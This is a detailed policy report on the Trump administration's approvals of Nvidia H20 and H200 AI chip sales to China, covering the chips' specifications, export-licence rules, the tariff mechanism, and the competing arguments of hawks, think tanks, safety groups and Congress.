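# Reactions across US policy camps to approved Nvidia H20 and H200 sales to China

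## The chips, the export licences and the groups in the dispute

The H20 and the H200 are data-centre chips for artificial intelligence (AI) made by the American company Nvidia. In August 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump approved sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for that market with reduced computing power, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip from the Hopper generation, with a 25 per cent charge. Chips from the newer Blackwell generation remained barred. For years before these approvals, Republicans and Democrats had broadly agreed that China should not get the most capable American AI chips and that security limits on exports should not be bargained over. The approvals departed from both positions, and think tanks, advocacy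 groups and congressional committees have argued over them since.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for multiplying inputs by them. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) distinguished two uses of chips: training, the heavy computation that develops a model from vast datasets, and inference, the ongoing work of running the finished model to answer users. Both consist of enormous numbers of parallel multiplications and additions, which suit graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells.

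A chip's speed at training and inference depends largely on its computing power and its memory bandwidth. Computing power is the number of operations it can perform each second. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move each second between its memory and the circuits that calculate. Training depends mostly on computing power, because the chip applies each parameter it fetches to a large batch of text at once. Inference has two stages. First, the model reads the user's whole prompt in parallel. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes this "prefill" stage as the more compute-intensive one. Then the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each new token.

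Some rough arithmetic makes the difference plain. A model with 13 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 26 gigabytes. According to Architects' Tech Alliance, in *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*, the H20 moves 4.0 terabytes a second from memory and performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Fetching the whole model once therefore takes about 6.5 milliseconds. The calculation for one token, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. While it writes an answer for a single user, the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, and doubling its computing power would hardly help. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens the balance flips: one fetch of 6.5 milliseconds, but about 180 milliseconds of calculation. (These are ideal figures. Serving many users at once also shifts some weight back to computing power, since one fetch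 then serves several answers.)

A chip with modest computing power and fast memory can be a poor choice for training a large model but a very good one for running it (inference). The newsletter ChinaTalk based its case against the H20 on this point in *Ban the H20*. The Institute for Progress argued in *The H20 Problem* that inference, once a secondary concern, has also become central to training. Developers now use inference to generate many attempted answers from a model, then train the model on the successful ones.

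### How the rules measure a chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president power over exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, exercises that power day to day and keeps a list of controlled products. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control. For advanced chips, the description is a set of performance limits, so a chip is controlled based on what it can do, regardless of its name or maker.

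The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defined it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers' data sheets count that step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, the score is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

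The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 148 × 16, or 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the limits in the 2023 rule begins. BIS also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic silicon, to stop buyers from getting round the rule with larger numbers of small chips. A chip with the H20's TPP avoids the density limit only if that silicon covers more than 740 square millimetres, a very large area for a chip. Neither formula includes memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could cut the H20's computing power to fit the rule and leave its memory fast.

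The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to design chips for China that complied with US export controls. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, saying they would help China modernise its military and surveillance. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, recounts that Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by slowing the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. BIS found that some chips outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. In October 2023 it replaced the old limits with limits on TPP and performance density, which covered the A800 and H800, and extended the licence requirement to more countries through which chips might reach China. The following month Nvidia announced the H20, a modified H100 with fewer working cores.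 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100. Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when the Commerce Department told the company that it needed one.

### How BIS decides on a licence

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and describes the product, the parties and the intended use. Under *Part 750*, the bureau's regulation for this process, BIS has nine days to act on the application or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. They have 30 days from referral to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

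If the departments disagree on an application, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides first. A department that objects can appeal to an advisory committee, which votes, then to a board of the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and finally to the president. Each application should be decided or referred to the president within 90 days, although negotiations with the applicant over conditions can pause this period. Fergusson and colleagues noted that the president has no deadline.

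Congress has no formal role in approving chip sales to China. For arms sales above certain values, by contrast, the administration must give Congress 30 days' notice (15 for close allies), and Congress can pass a resolution to block the sale. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would create a similar step for advanced chips.

The standard that reviewers apply matters more than the review process. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits, with no presumption against it. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for controlled chips going to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) cited lawyers who describe that standard as "effectively barring" exports.

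The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) includes an estimate of 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. BIS can still refuse a licence or attach conditions, but the review standard largely determines the outcome before BIS reads an application. BIS can also change the standard quickly, because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual public notice and comment. The January change took effect on the day it was published.

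### The four camps

China hawks put limiting China's military and technological power ahead of trade with it, and they usually want chip controls as tight as the government can enforce. Their reasoning starts from China's shortage of advanced chips. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser whom Khawam quoted, called that shortage, and China's inability to make the chips at scale, the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI.

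Deregulatory think tanks generally favour free markets and light regulation of technology. Because an export control limits what a private firm may sell, they tend to ask what harm it does and whether it works. They can draw on serious arguments, and not only from free-market writers. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that restrictions have sped up Chinese investment and workarounds while possibly eroding American firms' market share, revenue and capacity for research. Their free-market outlook also gives these think tanks a reason to dislike a government taking a cut of a company's sales.

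AI safety groups work to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, such as its use in building weapons or the loss of human control over it. China is not their main subject, but they care about chips because a developer needs large numbers of them to train a leading model, and governments can count and restrict hardware far more easily than software. Their concerns partly match the official case for controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2023 rule in part by the danger that leading AI models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction.

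The congressional committees with power over exports want at least a say in how the executive branch uses the authority Congress delegated to it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee handles export control bills in the House, and the Senate Banking Committee does so in the Senate. The House Select Committee on China investigates, holds hearings and publishes findings, but it cannot advance legislation. Members of these committees disagree with one another, so a committee's vote is a better guide to its position than a letter from its chair.

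People and institutes can belong to more than one camp. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs House Foreign Affairs and introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, is both a hawk and a committee chair. The Institute for Progress often argues for removing regulation that slows innovation, yet it has defended the rationale for chip controls as "sound". Businesses also disagree. Nvidia wants to sell the chips, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam pointed out that each company's argument matches its commercial interest, since chipmakers profit from Chinese customers and AI developers compete with them.

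### Two separate questions

The dispute involves two disagreements, and people who agree on one often disagree on the other. The first is whether China should get the chips. The Asia Society groups the possible policies into three options: banning all such chips, keeping the existing limits, or adopting a sliding scale that lets American firms keep selling in China while protecting the most advanced technology.

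The other question is whether the government may take a share of the price. The issue is partly legal, because the Export Clause of the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees in connection with licence applications. The Congressional Research Service reported that some former US officials also objected on principle to trading national security decisions for trade concessions or government revenue.

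A free-market economist can welcome the sales and call the payment an illegal tax. A hawk who expects the chips to strengthen China's military will not be reassured by a 25 per cent charge, and may think it makes matters worse by giving the Treasury a reason to want more sales. Others may accept both the sales and the charge, as the White House does. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because the administration made the payment part of the deal. The Congressional Research Service observed that if a chipmaker defeated the charge in court, the government could respond by denying the licences.

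## How the H20 and H200 sales were approved

The Trump administration began by stopping H20 sales. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to export the chip to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed both messages to investors and said the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits had not covered memory bandwidth.

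Nvidia could still apply for licences, but in practice the market closed, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) described the chip as barred. Nvidia warned that it would lose up to about $5.5 billion on unsold H20s, related purchase commitments and reserves. The final charge was $4.5 billion, nearly as much as the $4.6 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia (2025) reported for the same quarter.

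### The H20 reversal, July and August 2025

In mid-July Nvidia said it would reapply for H20 licences and that the government had assured it of approval. Officials linked the change to trade talks. In April China had restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and American manufacturers were running short. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the H20 in its magnet deal with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" in the talks. Lutnick also argued that the H20 was well behind Nvidia's best products and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

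Linking the sales to rare earths departed from past practice. In April the government had justified the licence requirement by citing a security risk, and the chip had not changed by July. An official could argue that the magnets were worth more to American security than the H20 was to China's. But that would justify the approval as a trade, which gives China a reason to restrict something else when it next wants a chip.

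Sales still required licences after this assurance. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government began reviewing applications in late July. By the call on 27 August, a few Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them.

Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licences. Egypt Independent reported that the agreement followed a meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump told reporters on 11 August that he had first asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had negotiated the figure down. He also called the H20 "obsolete".

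That word fits poorly with the warning about supercomputers four months earlier. It has some basis because Blackwell chips are far better at training, but the H20 was still a strong chip for inference, and Chinese companies had just bought billions of dollars' worth in a single quarter. The claim also didn't explain why the government should charge for permission, since a chip that posed no risk hardly needed a licence and the payment did nothing to reduce any risk there was.

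The government never put the 15 per cent into a regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that Kress spoke only of an "expectation" among officials, and that Nvidia warned in a filing that any such request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. Nvidia held back H20 shipments that quarter because officials had issued no guidance on the payment. Kress thought the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased. At 15 per cent, the government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million. Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

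By Nvidia's account, the H20 licences brought in only about $60 million in revenue, because the Chinese government had restricted purchases.

### The H200 announcement, December 2025

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the United States. He said he had told President Xi Jinping, who had responded positively, and that the same approach would apply to AMD and other American chipmakers. The deal excluded Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributed the decision to intense lobbying by Huang, citing the technology news site The Information.

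Unlike the H20, the H200 was the same product that Nvidia sold to customers in the United States. Trump had described the H20 as obsolete, but that description did not fit the H200, and officials mostly offered other reasons for approving it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers." He also complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted.

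Officials who favoured the sale also pointed to the H20, which Chinese customers had not bought in quantity after August. They believed that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei had gained that business and that a better American chip might win some of it back. Nvidia argued much the same in its filings, saying that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger groups of customers and software developers.

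The history of the H20 supports only part of this. American rules did keep the chip out of China from April to July 2025, but after that the obstacle was Beijing. Nvidia (2026) told investors that Chinese government restrictions had left it unable to sell its H20 stock even with American licences. Offering the H200 made sense if Beijing was rejecting the H20 because it was too weak, but a faster chip would face the same barrier if Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips whatever Nvidia offered.

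### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

On 15 January 2026, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on case-by-case review took effect, changing the standard by which officials review licences. An announcement on social media could not have changed that standard. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, said in a BIS press release that controls should evolve with technology and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

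To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. On the makers' published figures, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS named, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second, and BIS evidently set the limits just above those figures. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far over the limit.

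A chip below both ceilings gets case-by-case review only if the exporter makes several certifications, with supporting data. Applications that neither include these nor commit to supplying them before export remain subject to the presumption of denial.

**Supply in the United States.** The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for use in the United States. This requirement covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so a delay to a Blackwell order would count against an H200 sale. The exporter must also show that production for China will not divert factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users. The test allows for "normal lead times", a term that is open to dispute when supply is this tight. Nvidia (2026) has reported waits of more than 12 months for some of its supplies.

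The rule caps shipments to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received. Its introduction defines the cap in units, while the binding text defines it in total computing power. The two measures give the same limit for a single model with fixed specifications. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China and Macau. The binding text counts all shipments to American customers from the chip's launch to the date of the application, so the allowance does not shrink as those customers move on to Blackwell.

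The cap also discourages new chips designed only for China, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero. Nvidia therefore could not repeat its H20 strategy of building a special model just under the performance limits. In its summary of the rule, BIS also limited the policy to products already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the binding text does not include that restriction.

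Before export, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States to confirm that their specifications don't exceed those in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be controlled by a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo, and must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch. BIS described the test in its press release as a check on "performance and security", but the rule lists only performance measures: TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity.

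The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, its list of restricted foreign parties, may not take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. These restrictions depend on Commerce's own definitions and lists. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security later approved sales to Alibaba, Tencent and other companies that the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

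The requirements cover remote use in detail because a cloud company can rent out a chip without moving it. The buyer must describe how it screens its customers and protects the site. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A cloud provider must also promise not to share the parameters, or weights, of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

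Much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer through the exporter. BIS said it would routinely check the relevant certifications by whatever methods it considered appropriate. It can check Nvidia's American sales against company records fairly easily. Finding out who is logging in to a data centre in China is much harder, and the rule doesn't require inspections there.

The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for chips sent from any other country and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Singapore therefore faces a stricter standard than it would for one in Shanghai.

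### One H200, from Taiwan to China

The restriction to exports from the United States also explains how the government collects its 25 per cent. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and under the January rule, direct shipments from there to China still face a presumption of denial. An H200 therefore has to go to the United States first, where the government charges an import duty on it.

Trump imposed the duty on 14 January 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect. He used Section 232, the 1962 trade law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) records that the commerce secretary had sent him the required report on chip imports on 22 December, two weeks after the H200 announcement. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25%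 Section 232 tariff* explains that the duty falls on a small group of advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, so an H200 bound for an American data centre is exempt.

For a chip with an approved Chinese buyer, the journey runs as follows.

1. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence, names the buyer and supplies the certifications. BIS and the other reviewing departments approve or refuse the application. This is where the licence applies, and the approval covers a set quantity for a particular customer.
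2. Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, makes the chip in Taiwan. Nvidia ships it to the United States.
3. The chip enters the country and Nvidia owes the 25 per cent tariff. On a chip with an import value of, say, $20,000, that is $5,000.
4. An American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment and certifies the specifications. Nvidia sends the certificate to BIS.
5. Nvidia exports the chip to China under the licence. Chinese customs officials then decide whether to let it in.
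6. The buyer installs the chip and has to keep to the promises in the application about security, customers and military use.

Nvidia told investors that its licences require an inspection in the United States and that, "as a result", every H200 in the programme is subject to the tariff. A buyer could learn the speed of a mass-produced chip without sending it to the United States, so the requirement makes more sense as a way to impose an import duty, though it also lets American officials check a shipment before it leaves the country.

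The United States normally refunds most of the duty on an imported product if the importer sends it abroad again. Every H200 bound for China would have qualified for this refund, known as drawback, but EY (2026) noted that the proclamation rules it out for these duties, so the government keeps the money. The BIS rule also requires testing in the "customs territory" of the United States, which appears to exclude foreign trade zones, sites on American soil that customs law treats as outside the country for duty purposes.

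Officials had described the 15 per cent charge in the August 2025 arrangement as a share of revenue, to be paid after a sale. The 25 per cent tariff is a tax on the chip's value when it enters the United States, so its share of the final price depends on how close that price is to the import value. Nvidia owes the tariff before the chip reaches China and gets no refund if Chinese customs officials turn the shipment away. By July 2026 the company reported that it had passed none of the tariff on to buyers and did not expect to. The administration put the tariff into a published legal instrument, which it never did for the H20 charge. Whether it may lawfully design an import duty for goods that will be exported is a separate question.

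BIS granted the first H200 licence in February 2026, for small amounts to specific customers. Shipments stayed low, and Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" of the chips had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

### Reported pressure on BIS staff

Case-by-case review gives officials a great deal of discretion. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. According to Stanciuc, two of them said Kessler had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Stanciuc's publication had not verified the account.

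Approving a sale over a department's objection is not improper in itself, because that department can appeal under the review process. Pressure from the head of the bureau would be more serious if it kept staff from examining an application properly or discouraged another department from appealing. Such pressure would also weaken the main defence of the January rule, that officials weigh each sale on its merits.

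BIS issued a statement on 20 November in response to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had released the day before. A spokesperson said the records showed a "long track record of transparency with Congress" about both approvals and rejections, and that licensing followed the January rule, which placed significant extra security requirements on applicants. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson did not address the claim about Kessler.

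Nvidia gave a different account. A company spokesperson said on the same day that review and licensing had taken more than half a year, with strict conditions and limited volumes. The House records also show that, in the applications it granted, BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips Nvidia and AMD had requested. The report could still be accurate, because the records stop at 11 May 2026 and The Information described pressure in the months before November. A slow process might also lead an official to push for a faster one.

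That week the administration moved to block Chinese companies from using the latest American chips remotely through data centres abroad. Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. Nvidia had already stopped shipping the H200 to China, though it still held licences.

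## How much the chips would help China, and the case for selling them

Supporters and critics of the sales mostly agree on the chips' specifications. They disagree about how many chips China would buy and whether buying them would slow the growth of its own chip industry.

### How the chips compare

Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The table compares two Ascend chips with Nvidia's H20, H200 and B300, a leading Blackwell chip. Computing power is the peak rate on 8-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second.

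| Chip | Computing power (8-bit) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 919 | 96 | 4.0 |

The H200 row follows SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. Nvidia advertises twice the computing power, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. For the 950DT, Huawei publishes totals for a 64-chip cabinet, which work out to 919 trillion operations a second per chip. The 910C's speed is inferred from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which put the H200 about 32 per cent ahead. The 910C's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

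Huawei's newer 950DT chip is slower than its older 910C at 8-bit work, but it has faster memory and can calculate with 4-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI, the 910C had two logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres for the 950, probably because it now depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

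Huawei's 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the H20 and three times its computing power. Huawei can therefore design a replacement for the H20, but it has nothing yet that equals the H200.

### 100,000 H200s, counted in H20s

Suppose a Chinese developer wants the equivalent of 100,000 H200s but can buy only H20s. The number it needs depends on the job.

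- To match the computing power: 100,000 × 1,979 ÷ 296 ≈ 669,000 H20s
- To match the memory bandwidth: 100,000 × 4.8 ÷ 4.0 = 120,000 H20s

The Institute for Progress used a price of $11,500 per H20. At that price, enough H20s to match the computing power would cost about $7.7 billion, and enough to match the bandwidth would cost about $1.4 billion.

Training is limited mainly by computing power. A run that takes 100,000 H200s two months would take 100,000 H20s more than 13 months, even if both chips worked at the same fraction of their peak speed. Generating answers is limited by memory bandwidth, and at that task the same H20s could do about 83 per cent of the H200s' work. Officials who called the H20 weak and critics who called it strong both had a fair case, because the officials were judging it on training and the critics on generating answers.

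When only the H20 was on offer, defenders of the sales could argue that China would run existing models more cheaply but would still struggle to train better ones. That argument had already weakened as developers used more inference within training, and it doesn't work for the H200, which is good at both training and inference.

The Institute for Progress described the H200 as "almost 6x as powerful" as the H20, but the ratio is 6.7 by its own figures. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also puts the ratio at more than six. The institute may have meant the increase, which is 5.7 times the H20's power.

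### How far the H200 is behind Blackwell

Supporters of the H200 sales stressed that the chip was no longer Nvidia's best. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, pointed out in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the H200's Hopper design dates from 2022. But Hopper chips remained useful despite their age. The Institute for Progress found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters still ran mainly on them.

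The institute also calculated that a Chinese developer could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as an American one made of B300s for about 50 per cent more money. A B300 server has 2.25 times the 8-bit computing power of an H200 server. Renting 2.25 H200 servers costs about 23 per cent more than renting one B300 server, and they need 2.25 times the networking equipment and about 52 per cent more electricity. In the institute's model, servers make up 71 per cent of a cluster's cost, networking 19 per cent and energy 10 per cent. Weighted by those shares, the extra cost is about 45 per cent, which the Chinese government could afford to subsidise.

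This result holds for 8-bit training. Unlike Hopper chips such as the H200, Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, and a B300 does this three times as fast as it calculates with 8-bit numbers. The institute knew of no leading developer that had trained a large model with 4-bit numbers by late 2025, but it expected some to try in 2026. If they succeeded fully, a dollar spent on an H200 cluster would buy about a fifth as much training as one spent on B300s.

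Nvidia had advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 for inference. The institute argued that this compared Blackwell's best case with Hopper's worst. It divided the 30 by 2 for number formats, by 3.5 for networking and by 2.5 for price, which left an advantage of 1.7 times. The networking adjustment is the least certain because it depends on Chinese engineers being able to link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Industry experts told the institute that without such links, Blackwell would be 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective as the H200 on typical large models.

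### Projections of the American lead

The Institute for Progress then estimated how much computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026. It converted every chip into B300 equivalents and added them up under nine scenarios for H200 exports. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would on Blackwells, but get 70 per cent as much computing power for the money. It also allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies, some smuggling of Blackwells, and American losses where H200 production took factory capacity from Blackwells.

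| Policy | US lead if American firms use 8-bit numbers | US lead if they use 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 exports | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

With a 21-fold US lead, China gets about 5 per cent as much new computing power as the United States. With a fourfold lead it gets 25 per cent, and with a 1.3-fold lead it gets 77 per cent. The institute earlier estimated that unlimited sales of the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Trump declined to approve, could have put China slightly ahead.

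The projections with exports are based on uncapped shipments, but the January 2026 rule capped them. They also depend on a guess that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy H200s in volume. The institute expected large purchases because China had no competing chip and had not restricted purchases of the H200. Chinese restrictions later prevented Nvidia from selling all the H200s that its licences covered.

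The institute's forecast of China's own production has held up better. It expected China to make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei alone will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia's output to equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the high end of Epoch's range.

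Those figures cover one company in each country. Nvidia accounts for about 63 per cent of American production in the Institute for Progress model, and Epoch AI puts Huawei at about 80 per cent of China's. Scaling both figures up to national totals gives China roughly 3 per cent of American output, or a US lead of about 33 to one. That is more Chinese production than the institute forecast, but the lead is still within its range of 21 to 49.

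Huawei's total also overstates its position. Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which use slower memory because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that leading AI chips rely on. According to TrendForce, a card built on the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes a second, about a third of the H20's. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use foreign HBM, which Huawei stockpiled before American controls took effect or obtained through smuggling. Only about 240,000 chips have Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and calculates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company used only Chinese HBM.

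The Institute for Progress did not expect Huawei to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026, however, Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei plans to double performance with that generation, which would bring it level with the H200 in computing power. But 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that Huawei cut its planned 960 system from 15,488 linked chips to 4,096. Huawei's rotating chairman also admitted that the company could not meet demand even within China, a shortage that an earlier launch does little to ease.

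### The case for selling

Jensen Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, while a ban gives Huawei a protected market to grow in. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that, in remarks prepared for House investigators on 1 December 2026, he warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, similarly argued in July 2025 that selling weaker American chips would deny Huawei a huge home market that it could use to expand and compete abroad.

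Software is one reason Chinese developers depend on Nvidia. Developers program Nvidia chips with CUDA, the company's set of programming tools, and moving that work to another maker's chips takes time and skilled engineers. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand.

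A ban could help Huawei improve CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Leading AI developers push chips to their limits and find faults that the chipmaker can then correct, which is partly how CUDA became so good. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for CANN, and that American export controls add to the pressure on them to try. This is the best evidence for Huang's position, because Huawei could not get this help with money alone.

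The Institute for Progress accepted that a complete ban could push Chinese developers and Huawei closer together, but argued that Beijing was already doing so. It added that better software would do Huawei little good if the company could not make enough chips. That argument is convincing while the shortage lasts, but it would weaken if Chinese factories caught up, since Huawei would then have both the chips and several years of improved software.

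Huang and Sacks also expect sales to take customers and revenue from Huawei. That would happen if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell. In May 2026 Huang suggested that China was well supplied, saying it had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", as Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* reported. He added that Huawei was exporting its technology around the world. But four months later Huawei said that it could not meet demand from Chinese buyers and was in no position to expand abroad in the near term.

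Huawei's account is more believable because the company is short of memory chips. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold in China adds to the country's supply without taking a sale from Huawei. H200 sales might still lower the price Huawei can charge, and they could affect decisions about building factories, which depend on expected demand several years ahead. Those effects are slower and smaller than the loss of customers Huang describes.

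Revenue from China could also pay for American research. Huang put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in May 2025, and even a modest share would fund a lot of engineering. But Nvidia reported that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. It also took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year.

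Larger sales to China would bring in more money, but only revenue Nvidia wouldn't otherwise earn could fund extra research. When factories are full, making H200s for China means giving up other sales, and the Institute for Progress thought Blackwells probably earned more per wafer. The research argument therefore holds only if factories have spare capacity and Chinese buyers want the chips.

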